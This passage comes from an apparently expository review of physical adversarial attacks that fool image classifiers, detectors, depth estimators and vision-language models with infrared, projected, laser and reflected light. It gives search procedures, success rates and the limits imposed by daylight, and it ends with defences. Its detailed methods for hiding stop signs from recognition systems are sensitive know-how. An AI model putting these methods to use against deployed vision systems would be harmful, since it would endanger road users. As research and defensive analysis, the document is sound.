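Zimmer and colleagues compared their infrared attack with the visible-light projector attack of Lovisotto and colleagues. In simulated light of 120 lux, the infrared attack succeeded on all 100 pictures of a stop sign after an average of 2.4 queries, which they describe as on par with the projector's published results. The two methods were not tested on the same sign under the same conditions, but the comparison suggests that an attacker loses little in dim light by giving up the choice of colour.

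A possible reason is that the camera used by Kühr and colleagues records infrared light as magenta, one of the colours that worked best in their experiments with visible light. They built a visible version of their spinning display and held coloured circles in front of a stop sign. Blue, cyan and magenta circles produced a wrong label in every frame, while yellow ones did so in at most 60 per cent of frames and often in none.

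An infrared filter defeats these attacks if it blocks the lamp's wavelength. Kühr and colleagues tested the same sensor with and without a filter. Two classifiers mislabelled every image of the attacked sign without the filter but labelled every image correctly with it, with an average confidence of about 93 per cent. Man and colleagues had left infrared out of their work because such filters can block it. The filter has no effect on ghosts made of visible light. It also makes a camera less sensitive in the dark, which is why some cameras lack one.

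### What the attacker has to control

The three methods require different kinds of access and give the attacker different control over the picture.

| | Ghosts in the lens | Delays inside the camera | Infrared on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A projector that stays aimed at the lens | Control of a modulator in the optics | A lamp with a view of the object |
| Adjustable values in the tests | 3,072 at 1 m, 12 at 5 m | 50,176 | 256, each on or off |
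| Effect of one value | Colour of one block | A slight change to the whole picture | One fixed tint in one block |
| Harder to change | Objects in strong daylight | Plain surfaces | Surfaces that reflect little infrared |

The number of adjustable values predicts an attack's success poorly. The modulator has by far the most adjustable values, but in simulation it often failed to produce any wrong label, because each delay affects the whole picture and no delay can recolour a plain surface. The infrared attack usually produced the attacker's chosen label with 256 blocks that were either tinted or not. Its task was easier, with 43 labels instead of 1,000, and it could change the picture as strongly as the lamp allowed because people can't see the tint.

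## What can be done with lasers, spotlights and trial and error instead of gradients?

The infrared attack on traffic signs used a random search instead of gradients. The same method works with visible light if a few numbers fully describe the light, such as the position, width, angle, colour and brightness of a beam. The search changes these numbers, checks the classifier's output probabilities and keeps the changes that help the attack. It doesn't need the classifier's weights or a differentiable forward model.

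In the first projector experiment, Nichols and Jasper used a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels with only one lit. They searched over five numbers: that pixel's row, column, and red, green and blue values. Their search method, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidate patterns. It makes a new candidate by adding part of the difference between two candidates to a third. If three candidates have their lit pixels in columns 10, 20 and 14, the new pixel might go in column 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. The steps are large while the candidates are spread out and shrink as the candidates gather around a good pattern.

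Nichols and Jasper projected every candidate onto the real object and classified the resulting photograph. Each trial therefore included the effects of the lens, the surface and the room light, so they didn't have to model these effects. For a printed picture of a horse, the probability of "horse" fell from 98 to 22 per cent. For a toy car, "automobile" fell from 89 to 43 per cent, and "truck" became the top label at 57 per cent.

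They then tested ten figurines, one for each of the classifier's classes, and added two controls: plain white light from the projector, and white light with one randomly chosen pixel. The classifier gave the correct label almost 100 per cent probability for the car, bird, horse and ship under every type of light. The table gives the average probability of the correct label, in per cent, for the other six.

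| Figurine | No added light | White light | Random pixel | Searched pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100.0 | 15.1 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Cat | 99.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Deer | 99.9 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 47.3 |
| Dog | 99.3 | 51.2 | 48.2 | 38.6 |
| Frog | 88.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Truck | 100.0 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 |

Plain white light accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the search was clearly better only for the dog. The last column understates the best pattern because it averages all 200 candidates, including poor early ones. But comparing the lowest results would favour the search, which had 200 noisy measurements to choose from while each control had 20. Its lowest would be lower even if the search had achieved nothing. The figurine test is good evidence that added light can disrupt a classifier, but only weak evidence that searching for the right pixel helps.

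### Why one pixel stops working

When Huang and Ling tried the method with patterns of 256 by 256 pixels and classifiers for 1,000 classes, even a block enlarged to 41 by 41 pixels never produced the chosen label.

The lit area alone cannot explain this. One pixel in a 32 by 32 pattern covers about 0.1 per cent of the area, while the enlarged block covered 2.6 per cent. Huang and Ling point to the larger images, the hundredfold increase in the number of classes and the simplicity of a coloured square, which resembles very few objects.

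More squares would allow a more detailed pattern, but each one adds five numbers to the search. With ten possible values per number, one square has 100,000 settings and two squares have 10 billion. An evolutionary search tests only a tiny fraction of them, but it needs more trials as their number grows, and each trial takes a real projection and photograph. Even with one square, Huang and Ling needed a minute per attack and 33 minutes for all the attacks on a set-up. Their gradient method took 10 minutes, including the training of its forward model, because it can compute many patterns at once in simulation.

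### Searching for a laser beam

Most later attacks avoid this delay by searching in simulation. The program draws the light onto an image file, sends the file to the classifier and repeats. Only the final result has to work with real light. Duan, Mao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Laser Beam* (2021), describe a beam by its wavelength, angle, position, width and brightness. Their program adds the beam's colour to the pixels along a line, with a faint glow on either side, and searches as follows:

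1. Get the probability of the correct label without a beam, and store it as the best value so far.
2. Draw a random beam within the allowed limits.
3. Pick one of the five numbers and a step size at random, and try both increasing and decreasing that number.
4. Move any value that is out of range back to its limit, draw the beam on the picture and query the classifier.
5. If the probability of the correct label is no higher than the best value, keep the change and store the new probability.
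6. Stop if the classifier now gives a wrong label.
7. Otherwise go back to step 3. When the steps run out, start again from step 2 with a new beam.

Suppose a classifier gives "banana" a score of 90 per cent. Turning a random beam by 10 degrees one way raises the score to 93 per cent, so the program rejects the change. Turning it the other way lowers the score to 60 per cent, so the program keeps that change. Widening the beam then lowers the score to 35 per cent, another label ranks first, and the search ends.

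Because the search accepts only improvements, it can get stuck with a beam that no single step improves. Restarting it makes success more likely. On 1,000 pictures that the classifier ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, the search succeeded in 72.8 per cent of cases with one start, 89.6 per cent with 50 starts and 95.1 per cent with 200. With 200 starts, it needed 834 queries on average.

Beams not tuned to the picture also caused many errors. A yellow beam in a fixed position led to wrong labels for 58.9 per cent of a random sample of pictures, and a beam one pixel wide did so for 30.8 per cent. Both figures may be too high, because ResNet-50 labelled only 78 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. If the sample included pictures it already got wrong, those could account for up to 22 of the 30.8 points.

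### Four kinds of light

Other attacks keep this plan but change the light. *Adversarial Color Projection* (Hu, Shi and Tian, 2022) projects a patch of one colour. *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reflects sunlight or a flashlight beam onto the target as a coloured shape. *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a plain round spot that could pass for a reflection. In related attacks, *Adversarial Laser Spot* (Hu, 2022) tunes laser spots with a genetic algorithm, and *Adversarial Neon Beam* (2022) uses coloured glows described by radius, intensity, colour and centre.

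All the results in the table are for untargeted attacks. The first three rows cover classifiers with 1,000 general classes, and the last covers traffic-sign classifiers.

| Light | Numbers searched in simulation | Search method | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam | 5 | Random steps with restarts | 95.1% | 100% indoors, 77.4% outdoors |
| Projected colour | 12 | Particle swarm | 97.6% | 74 of 74 photographs indoors, 92 of 112 outdoors |
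| Reflected shape | 9 or 10 | Particle swarm | 97.2–99.8% | 39 of 48 in sunlight, 42 of 48 with a flashlight |
| Round white spot | 3 | Estimated gradient | 61–99% | 4 of 4 signs by day, 4 of 4 at night |

In a particle swarm, many candidates search at the same time, and each moves partly towards the best settings found so far. Hu and colleagues update each candidate θ and its velocity v with

v ← 0.9 v + 1.6 r₁ (own best − θ) + 2.0 r₂ (swarm's best − θ), then θ ← θ + v

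where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the candidate moving in its old direction, which can carry it past a setting that would trap the laser search.

Hsiao and colleagues adjust so few parameters that they can estimate a gradient directly. Their program makes small changes to the spot's centre and radius and records the effect on the loss. This takes a handful of queries, whereas the same measurement for a full projection pattern would take almost 200,000 photographs. Their success rate levelled off after about 120 queries.

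#### From the simulation to the real object

The physical tests were small, and their results mostly favoured the attacker. Duan and colleagues tested three objects indoors against a black background, and a stop sign outdoors. In their physical tests, Hu and colleagues lit the whole object instead of searching for a position, so they had only the colour and its intensity to choose. Wang and colleagues shone light in eight colours on six printed pictures and photographed the results from two metres away. Hsiao and colleagues attacked four real signs on their campus and succeeded on all four, but a method that works half the time would do the same once in 16 tries.

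The simulations are also less realistic than the forward models for projectors. Wang and colleagues lay a translucent shape over the picture, so the shape's colour partly replaces what was there. At 70 per cent opacity, the most they allow, pure blue changes the red, green and blue values of a white surface from (0.80, 0.80, 0.80) to (0.24, 0.24, 0.94). Real blue light cannot itself lower the red and green values, although they might fall somewhat if the camera shortens its exposure. Some of the simulated successes may therefore depend on pictures that no lamp could produce. Wang and colleagues did correct the colours by measuring how each coloured sheet looked in the reflected light, instead of using the sheet's own colour.

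Hsiao and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a sign looks with a spot of light on it, then adjusted the network to each real sign with a 20-second video. This adjustment improves the prediction, but someone must light the real sign before computing the attack.

None of the papers on these four kinds of light compares its physical results with random light of the same colour and brightness. In the figurine test, most of the apparent benefit of searching disappeared when that comparison was made. Two results suggest that brightness explains much of the success here too. Hu and colleagues found that each of 27 colours, even plain grey, fooled ResNet-50 on at least 77.8 per cent of pictures. In the physical tests by Wang and colleagues, three classifiers failed equally often, although the search had used only one of them.

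### Thousands of numbers with a real projector

*Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) returns to searching with real light, in a stronger form. It attacks programs that estimate how far away each part of a picture is, rather than classifiers. Its "physics-in-the-loop" method tests every candidate pattern by projecting and photographing it, as Nichols and Jasper did.

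The researchers wanted to make an object vanish from the estimated scene. They photographed a one-twelfth scale model of a room without the object, computed a depth map from that photograph and used it as the target. Their program then looked for a pattern on the object that brought the estimated depths as close as possible to the target.

They adjusted the pattern pixel by pixel with an evolution strategy called sep-CMA-ES. It keeps an average pattern and a spread for each value in it. In each round, it draws about 30 new patterns from that distribution instead of combining old ones, tests them, and moves the average and the spreads towards the best ones. The rule the researchers used to set the number of patterns per round implies that they were adjusting roughly 3,000 to 16,000 values.

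Such a search takes many photographs. One experiment tested 28 patterns in each of 900 rounds, which took 25,200 photographs, and the longest tested 32 patterns in each of 1,700 rounds, which took 54,400. At the speed of Huang and Ling's equipment, the two experiments would take about two and a half hours and five and a half hours. An attacker who instead computed gradients by measuring each value's effect separately would need 54,400 photographs for just three to five steps.

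Kusakabe and colleagues also ran the search in a simulator. The resulting pattern made half of a locker disappear in simulation but had a much weaker effect when they projected it. The search with real light worked about as well on the real locker as the simulator search had in simulation. In other tests, a sofa disappeared except for an armrest that the pattern did not cover.

On a newer model, Depth Anything v2, the attack reduced a locker's "presence rate" to 0.312, on a scale where 1 means fully present and 0 means gone. The researchers say the patterns are strong and easy to see. The attack also requires the scene to stay still for hours while the attacker reads the victim model's output after every photograph. A laboratory can easily arrange this when testing its own system, but it is hard to imagine an outsider doing so.

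### A triangle of light and models that describe pictures

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues attacked vision-language models with a coloured triangle defined by nine numbers: two for the centre of a circle, one for its radius, three for the triangle's colour and three for the angles that place its corners on the circle. The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most about 5 per cent of a square picture.

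A genetic algorithm searches over these numbers. It starts with 50 random triangles and picks the better ones as parents. It then makes new triangles by swapping some of the parents' numbers and changing a few at random. The search can run for 200 generations, or about 10,000 queries, far more than the laser or the white spot needed.

The score that the program minimises is

log(probability of the correct label) − entropy of all the probabilities

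The logarithm helps the search continue when the probability is already small, because a drop from 2 to 1 per cent counts as much as a drop from 80 to 40. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels, so the second term rewards uncertain predictions. Minimising the plain probability left one CLIP-type model with an accuracy of 40 per cent. Using the logarithm lowered that to 28 per cent, and adding the entropy term lowered it to 23 per cent.

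Zhao and colleagues then gave the altered pictures to models that write captions and answer questions, rather than classify images, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. One model counted about 100 bears in a picture of three. For LLaVA-1.5, the score for captions fell from 78.6 to 56.2 per cent, and the share of questions answered correctly fell from 68 to 24 per cent.

All these figures come from edited image files. To test the attack physically, Zhao and colleagues lit real objects with a flashlight and filmed them for 5 to 7 seconds. They show examples, such as a backpack that a model classified as a vase, and give the share of misclassified frames for individual videos. They don't report a success rate over all attempts, so the physical results show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

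Their comparison also includes the white-spot method of Hsiao and colleagues, which had fooled traffic-sign classifiers most of the time but lowered the accuracy of the four CLIP-type models by at most 3 percentage points. A spot without colour may be too weak a change to fool models larger than sign classifiers, which are small networks trained on a narrow set of pictures.

### Fewer numbers, less control

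When queries are limited, a simple shape of light can succeed more often than a more flexible one. Hsiao and colleagues tested several shapes on two sets of traffic signs, allowing each shape 120 queries. Circles, which are defined by three numbers, succeeded in 81 and 63 per cent of cases, while triangles, which need six, succeeded in 69 and 30 per cent. The number of parameters is not the only factor, though, since pentagons need ten and still did better than triangles.

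This simplicity gives the attacker less control over the label. Five numbers can produce only a small range of pictures, and perhaps none of them gets the label that the attacker wants. In the laser tests, the colour of the beam influenced the label. Blue-green and green beams made "tennis ball" more common, yellow and orange beams "rapeseed", and red beams "volcano". But "tennis ball" rose only from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent of all labels, so an attacker who wanted that label would rarely get it by shining a green beam at an arbitrary object.

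A targeted search is more realistic when there are fewer labels or more values to adjust. The infrared attack on traffic signs had both advantages. Kusakabe and colleagues came close to a chosen depth map by adjusting thousands of values, but they needed tens of thousands of photographs.

Simple light also has to be strong. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, projected colour succeeded on 24.6 per cent of pictures at an intensity of 0.1, 61.9 per cent at 0.3 and 97.5 per cent at 0.8. Unlike a pattern computed from gradients, a single patch of colour changes many pixels in ways that do not help the attack. Duan and colleagues accept that people can see their laser beam and rely on keeping it brief, since it only has to be on while the camera takes the picture.

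## Does a pattern still work from another angle, on another model or in daylight?

Researchers tested most of the projected patterns described so far with the same camera position, classifier and room light that the patterns were computed for. Under those conditions, Huang and Ling succeeded in 85 to 100 per cent of untargeted attacks, depending on the classifier and the strength of the pattern. A passing car, a second camera or a change in the weather would alter at least one of these conditions.

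### What changes when the camera moves

Projected light on a matte surface stays in place like paint when the camera moves, but part of the pattern can disappear from the picture. The projector also lights the wall behind an object, and an attack computed for one camera can use the wall as well as the object. If a teddy bear stands 50 centimetres in front of the wall, moving the camera 30 degrees to the side shifts the part of the wall it hides by 50 × tan 30°, or about 29 centimetres. The bear may then cover a patch the attack relied on, or the patch may fall outside the picture. *CAPAA* gives examples of both.

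When the camera views the surface from another angle, the visible part of the pattern has a different shape in the image. A flat surface looks 13 per cent narrower from 30 degrees to the side and 46 per cent narrower from 57 degrees. The attacker computed the gradient for the original pixel positions, so some of the pattern's changes to the image may now favour the correct label. On a shiny surface, the amount of projected light that reaches the camera also changes.

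Gnanasambandam and colleagues projected a pattern onto a real metal stop sign that made a classifier label it "speed limit 60". The pattern still worked after they moved the camera by 30 degrees and after they zoomed in, but failed when they zoomed out a long way. It had a separate value for every pixel, and a small picture of the sign averages neighbouring values together. The paper shows single photographs of one sign, so the test gives no success rate.

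### Keeping the pattern on the object

*CAPAA* tries to solve the problem of the hidden background by concentrating the pattern on the object. It uses Grad-CAM++ to estimate which parts of a picture contribute most to a classifier's label. The attack multiplies its gradient by this "attention map", so it mainly changes the pattern on those parts. It also adds up the losses of three classifiers, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception v3, to compute one pattern meant to fool all of them.

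The researchers computed patterns for ten objects, using one camera position for each. They then photographed the projections from that position, from 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and with focal lengths 5 millimetres shorter and longer. The table gives averages over four pattern strengths.

| Method | Untargeted success | Average Delta E |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 64.68% | 3.43 |
| CAPAA, one classifier at a time | 61.75% | 3.07 |
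| CAPAA without the attention map | 82.02% | 3.47 |
| CAPAA | 82.02% | 3.05 |

The attention map made the patterns fainter but did not raise the average success rate. The percentages work out to 689 successes in 840 trials both with and without it. The map slightly raised the success rate for the faintest patterns and slightly lowered it for the stronger ones. Light on the background may have neither helped nor hurt the attack once the camera moved.

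CAPAA's lead over SPAA must therefore come mainly from attacking three classifiers together, and the way the researchers counted successes probably exaggerates it. CAPAA's percentages fit 210 trials at each strength, which is ten objects times seven camera settings times three classifiers. SPAA's percentages fit 630. For example, 68.73 per cent is 433 out of 630 but not a whole number out of 210. SPAA computes a separate pattern for each classifier, so the extra factor of three implies that the researchers also tested each pattern on the two classifiers it was not computed for. Their formula for the success rate, which averages every pattern over every classifier, supports this.

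SPAA's average success rate of 64.68 per cent therefore reflects both a new camera position and an unfamiliar classifier. If its patterns had fooled their own classifiers in every trial, that average would mean they fooled the other two 47 per cent of the time. We can't tell from the published average how much of the shortfall came from moving the camera.

### Computing one pattern for 18 views

A more direct remedy is to include many camera positions in the loss, as *VIPA* does with GS-ProCams, the forward model that can render a scene from any viewpoint. In each of 30 rounds, the program renders the scene from 18 positions, averages the losses for each of three classifiers and adds up the averages. As in SPAA, the program alternates between strengthening the pattern and making it fainter, but a targeted attack has to reach the confidence threshold for every combination of classifier and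 view.

A small example shows why averaging gradients across camera positions helps. Suppose one unit of light on patch A lowers the correct label's logit by 3 for a camera in front but raises it by 1 for a camera at the side. The same light on patch B lowers the logit by 2 for both cameras. The gradient for the front camera is (3, 2), and a step of length 1 in that direction lowers the logit by 3.6 from the front but by only 0.3 from the side. The average gradient is (1, 2). A step of the same length in that direction lowers the logit by 3.1 from the front and 1.3 from the side, so the attacker loses some of the effect from the front but gains about twice as much from the side.

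EOT also averages a loss over many conditions, but it usually simulates a new viewpoint by rotating or stretching a flat picture. These flat transformations cannot reveal the side of a teddy bear or shift the bear relative to the wall behind it. GS-ProCams can render both changes because it models the scene in three dimensions.

The main test used five scenes, with 20 new camera positions for each. The classifiers were Inception v3, ConvNeXt v2 and ViT (a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and compares them with one another). The table gives average success over three pattern strengths.

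| Method | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.33% | 7.22% |
| CAPAA | 56.89% | 18.78% |
| VIPA, one classifier at a time | 67.11% | 21.78% |
| VIPA | 74.89% | 32.00% |

The percentages here are consistent with each SPAA pattern being tested only on the classifier it was made for, and CAPAA's lead over SPAA in untargeted attacks disappears. This supports the suspicion that most of CAPAA's earlier lead came from testing SPAA's patterns on classifiers they weren't made for.

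VIPA outperforms both, but only about half of its advantage comes from changing the forward model and adding views. The rest appears when the program attacks all three classifiers together. This is surprising, because attacking one classifier is easier. A possible explanation is that several classifiers rely on the same features of an object and that these features also remain visible from many angles, but the experiments do not test this.

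Success varied widely between objects. VIPA's untargeted success rate was 63 per cent for a can of hair spray and 91 per cent for a jersey. Its targeted success rate was 18 per cent for making the classifiers label a water jug "coffeepot" and 56 per cent for making them label the jersey "sweatshirt". Both targets resemble the objects, so a randomly chosen target would probably be harder to achieve.

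Some of the untargeted successes may not be due to the projection. *VIPA* defines the correct label as the classifier's most frequent label across all the clean training views, because a classifier may label the same object a "wall clock" from one side and an "analog clock" from another. A trial would count as a success even if the label also changed in a clean photograph from the same test position. The published tables don't include error rates for clean photographs from the test positions, so we can't tell from them how often this happened.

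#### More views on different scenes

A second experiment varied the number of views in the loss and kept the other settings the same.

| Views in the loss | Untargeted | Targeted | Delta E, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.74% | 10.18% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 68.52% | 20.74% | 1.53 |
| 9 | 79.26% | 29.44% | 1.56 |
| 12 | 82.78% | 38.89% | 1.59 |
| 18 | 90.93% | 51.48% | 1.62 |

This is the best evidence that the views themselves matter. Stronger patterns may account for a small part of the gain, since the colour change grew by about 12 per cent. Success was still rising between 12 and 18 views, but the researchers chose 18 because too many views can cause the scene-reconstruction software to fail.

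The figures in this table are not directly comparable with those in the previous one. The researchers had taken the five original scenes apart and could not fully rebuild them, so they used three new ones. The same method with the same 18 views succeeded 74.89 per cent of the time on the old scenes and 90.93 per cent on the new ones. That 16-point difference is about as large as VIPA's lead over SPAA, so comparing 90.93 per cent with SPAA's 58.33 per cent would make the lead look twice as large as it was.

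The "unseen views" also covered a limited range. For the envelope scene, the test positions ranged from 10 to 57 degrees to the side but only from 63 to 75 centimetres away. Only the camera could move. According to *VIPA*, even a slight movement of the object misplaces the pattern and often forces the researchers to start again. Each scene took about 15 minutes to train and another 30 to 45 minutes to attack, so the program could not recompute the pattern fast enough to follow a moving object.

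#### Flat signs are easier

A traffic sign is flat, so stretching and shrinking a picture of it is a good substitute for photographing it from a new viewpoint. Lovisotto and colleagues used this in SLAP, an attack meant to make software miss a real stop sign 60 centimetres across. At every step, their program randomly changed the viewing angle (within 30 degrees), the sign's size, rotation and brightness, and the background.

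The tests covered two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, which search a whole picture for objects, and two sign classifiers, Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN, which label a cut-out sign. In a dim hall, with 120 lux of ambient light on the sign, all four failed to recognise it in 97 to 100 per cent of video frames. The camera moved between 1 and 12 metres from the sign and up to 30 degrees to either side.

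The coarse pattern helped at long range. It had 25 by 25 cells, each a single colour, so each cell still covered about one pixel on the smallest sign in the simulation, which was 25 pixels wide. Zooming out would have blurred the finer pattern of Gnanasambandam and colleagues.

The attack also worked from a moving car. Shortly before sunset, with about 120 lux on the sign, Lovisotto and colleagues drove towards it at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour, filming from 18 metres away down to about 7. They reused the patterns they had computed indoors for the same light level. The two classifiers never recognised the sign, and the two detectors missed it in more than 77 per cent of frames.

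An attack can also be harder from some angles even when the attacker computes a new pattern for each one. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) projected patterns onto a model car 33 centimetres long and improved them by photographing the result after each change. They made 81 runs, one for each combination of three projectors, three light levels, three distances and three angles. The median drop in the detector's confidence was 45 per cent with the car at 0 degrees to the camera, but 11 and 6 per cent with it turned 20 degrees to either side. The results varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant.

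In the same runs, the median drop rose from under 1 per cent at half a metre to 77 per cent at 1.5 metres. But the detector was probably already close to failing at 1.5 metres, since beyond that distance it could not detect the car even without a pattern. The result therefore does not show that attacks generally work better from farther away.

### Classifiers left out of the calculation

A pattern that fools three classifiers may still fail on others, because the program that computed it had access to the gradients of all three. A harder test is to try the pattern on a classifier that wasn't used to compute it.

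*CAPAA* tested four of these, using the same ten objects and seven camera settings. The table gives average untargeted success.

| Unseen classifier | CAPAA | SPAA |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 58.21% | 54.64% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 50.71% | 47.26% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 38.57% | 36.67% |
| Swin Transformer-Base | 29.29% | 26.67% |

CAPAA's success rate fell from 82 per cent on the three classifiers used to calculate its pattern to between 29 and 58 per cent on the others, where it led SPAA by 2 to 4 percentage points. On Swin, a type of vision transformer, that lead amounts to about seven of CAPAA's 280 trials. Each object accounts for 28 trials, so one unusual object could have produced the lead. Attacking three classifiers together therefore helps much more with those three than with a fourth.

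The supplement to *CAPAA* also reports a test on four classifiers, including ViT, in which the only object was a teddy bear. At the original camera position, the average success rate was 93.75 per cent for CAPAA and 35.94 per cent for SPAA. Over several positions, the rates were 48.75 and 15.31 per cent. But the figures again imply that the researchers tested each SPAA pattern on all four classifiers, so a pattern that fooled only the classifier it was computed for would score 25 per cent. Two of the four sets of SPAA patterns, including those computed for ViT, scored exactly 25 per cent at the original position.

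ViT was by far the hardest of the four classifiers for CAPAA to fool. From the original camera position, patterns at three of the four strengths succeeded. Over all positions, the success rates were 0, 20, 20 and 20 per cent, which probably means that each of those three patterns succeeded at one position out of five. If the five included the original position, as in the main experiment, ViT gave the correct label every time the camera had moved. VIPA's test also included ViT, and its success rate over all classifiers was much higher, but the two experiments used different objects and pattern strengths.

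Gnanasambandam and colleagues earlier showed two targeted attacks that transferred between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, one on a fountain and one on a teddy bear. They don't report how many attempts failed, so these cases show only that transfer can happen.

Patterns for traffic signs transferred best between models that do the same task. In the dim hall, SLAP patterns computed for the detector Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3, another detector, in 98.7 per cent of frames, and patterns for YOLOv3 hid it from Mask R-CNN in 73.4 per cent. Patterns for either detector never fooled the classifier Gtsrb-CNN and fooled Lisa-CNN, also a classifier, in only 16 to 22 per cent of frames.

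Lovisotto and colleagues also tested their patterns on Google's commercial image-recognition service, without knowing how it worked internally. At 120 lux, the service missed the sign in every tested frame when the patterns had been computed for either detector, and in 72 and 77 per cent of frames when they had been computed for the two sign classifiers. They used only frames taken within 6 metres, because the service missed most signs farther away even without an attack.

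As the surroundings got brighter, patterns lost their effect on other models much sooner than on the model they were made for. At 300 lux, the YOLOv3 pattern still fooled YOLOv3 in 96.5 per cent of frames but fooled Mask R-CNN in only 3.6 per cent. With the same pattern, Google's service missed the sign in 72 per cent of frames at 300 lux and 24 per cent at 600 lux. A pattern has to be stronger to fool an unfamiliar model, and a projector can't produce as strong a pattern in brighter surroundings.

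### How daylight weakens a projection

Let the projector add P lux to the sign at full power, and let ambient light supply A. The projector's largest possible share of the light is

s = P / (P + A)

The remaining share, 1 − s, shows the sign as it normally looks. Lovisotto and colleagues measured P at about 800 lux. In ambient light of 120 lux, the projector can make a spot nearly eight times as bright as ambient light alone. That ratio falls to 2.3 at 600 lux and to 1.04 in full sun of 18,000 lux. To regain in full sun the share it had at 120 lux, the projector would have to put 120,000 lux on the sign, 150 times the measured value.

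The table compares this share with the percentage of frames in which each model missed the sign. The researchers computed a new pattern for every model and light level, so the results show how well the method worked when the attacker knew both. The webcam that measured the colours set the exposure times automatically.

| Ambient light | Projector's largest share | Exposure | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
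|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 87% | 33 ms | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 180 lux | 82% | 25 ms | 99.9 | 91.0 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
| 300 lux | 73% | 18 ms | 96.5 | 14.0 | 48.0 | 100.0 |
| 440 lux | 65% | 12 ms | 49.5 | 3.3 | 43.7 | 97.4 |
| 600 lux | 57% | 9 ms | 17.8 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 57.5 |

The attack's success rate fell much faster than the projector's share of the light. At 440 lux, the attack on Mask R-CNN had almost stopped working, although the projector could still supply nearly two thirds of the light. This is partly because the webcam's exposure fell from 33 to 9 milliseconds between 120 and 600 lux, so the same projected light added only 27 per cent as much to each pixel. The ambient light's contribution rose by about a third over the same range. A detector also has a sharp threshold, so a modest loss of attack strength can let it detect the sign again in many frames.

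Some models were much harder to fool than others. Lovisotto and colleagues found that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its eight-sided outline alone, which light projected onto the sign cannot change. Lisa-CNN was the weakest and missed a few signs even without an attack.

Some of the errors in brighter light probably had little to do with the pattern's design. In dim light, the patterns computed for the two detectors never caused Gtsrb-CNN to miss the sign. At 440 lux, it missed the sign in about 40 per cent of frames with those patterns, compared with 43.7 per cent with its own. At 600 lux, it missed the sign in 32.5 per cent of frames with the YOLOv3 pattern and 7.2 per cent with its own. The researchers had pointed a floodlight at the sign to reach the higher light levels, and the glare or changed colours may have caused errors in this classifier whatever the projector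 showed. A test with the floodlight and a plain projection would show whether they did.

Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that their attack is feasible below about 400 lux, which they give as the light at sunrise or sunset on a clear day. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) also identifies poor performance in strong daylight as the main weakness of projected patterns and laser beams. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a printed patch whose effect changes under coloured light. This attack succeeded more often at 8 in the evening than in daylight, and almost never in strong light.

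Attacks that redirect sunlight avoid this problem because their light brightens with the ambient light, so its share of the total stays the same. That may be why the coloured reflections in Wang and colleagues' experiments usually worked in sunlight.

Biton and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to the attacker, that their patterns are robust to different lighting. The median drop in confidence was 12.7 per cent at 100 lux, 10.6 at 200 and 8.9 at 400, and the differences were not statistically significant. But a drop of about 10 per cent rarely hides an object, so the attack was already weak in most runs, leaving little effect for brighter light to reduce. The brightest setting was also a small fraction of full daylight. Projector brightness appeared to matter more, with a median drop of 30 per cent for a 6,000-lumen model and 7 per cent for one of 1,800 lumens, although this difference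 was also not significant, by a narrow margin.

Changing the camera's sensitivity is a much milder test than changing the light. A higher sensitivity brightens the ambient and projected light equally, so the projector's share stays the same until pixels saturate, whereas daylight reduces that share long before then. Gnanasambandam and colleagues computed a pattern for their metal stop sign at a sensitivity of ISO 800 and photographed it at settings from ISO 200 to 3200. The attack failed only at 3200, where many pixels had reached their maximum value. In a camera with a linear response, any pixel above a quarter of the maximum value at ISO 800 would saturate at ISO 3200.

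Dark surfaces remain a problem even in dim light, because a projector can change them only slightly. Biton and colleagues used a 6,000-lumen projector in ambient light of 100 lux to project patterns onto six cups that differed only in colour. The detector's confidence fell by 100 per cent for the white, light grey and yellow cups, 78 per cent for the green one, 46 per cent for the orange and 45 per cent for the blue. Colour probably matters as well as darkness, as it does with red paint. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the gap between the palest cups and the orange and blue ones is large.

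## What protects a camera system against hostile light?

Bright surroundings, dark surfaces and a change of camera position all weaken light-based attacks, and a defender can create some of these conditions. Other defences change the camera or the classifier, but most of them deal with only one kind of attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) finds that defences for image classifiers in general also tend to work against particular attacks, and that no single mechanism stops every attack.

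### More light on the scene

Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest lighting an object so strongly that its key features are close to saturation, or lighting it constantly with patterns chosen in advance. They leave both ideas to future research, and nobody appears to have tested either as a defence.

Extra light should help because it shrinks the feasible set, the range of changes that a projector can make to the photograph. For the light cloth in the earlier examples, room light gives a pixel value of 0.20 and the projector can add up to 0.40. If the defender's lamp adds another 0.60 and the camera keeps its exposure, the pixel starts at 0.80 and cannot go above 1, so the projector's range halves to 0.20. If the camera instead shortens its exposure to bring the pixel back to 0.20, the projector's range drops to 0.10. Too much light would also harm the defender, since saturated areas show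 no detail.

The stop-sign experiment by Lovisotto and colleagues comes closest to testing extra light as a defense. Brighter light on the sign made the attack fail in most frames on three of the four models. The researchers computed a new pattern for each light level, so the result holds even for an attacker who knows about the extra light.

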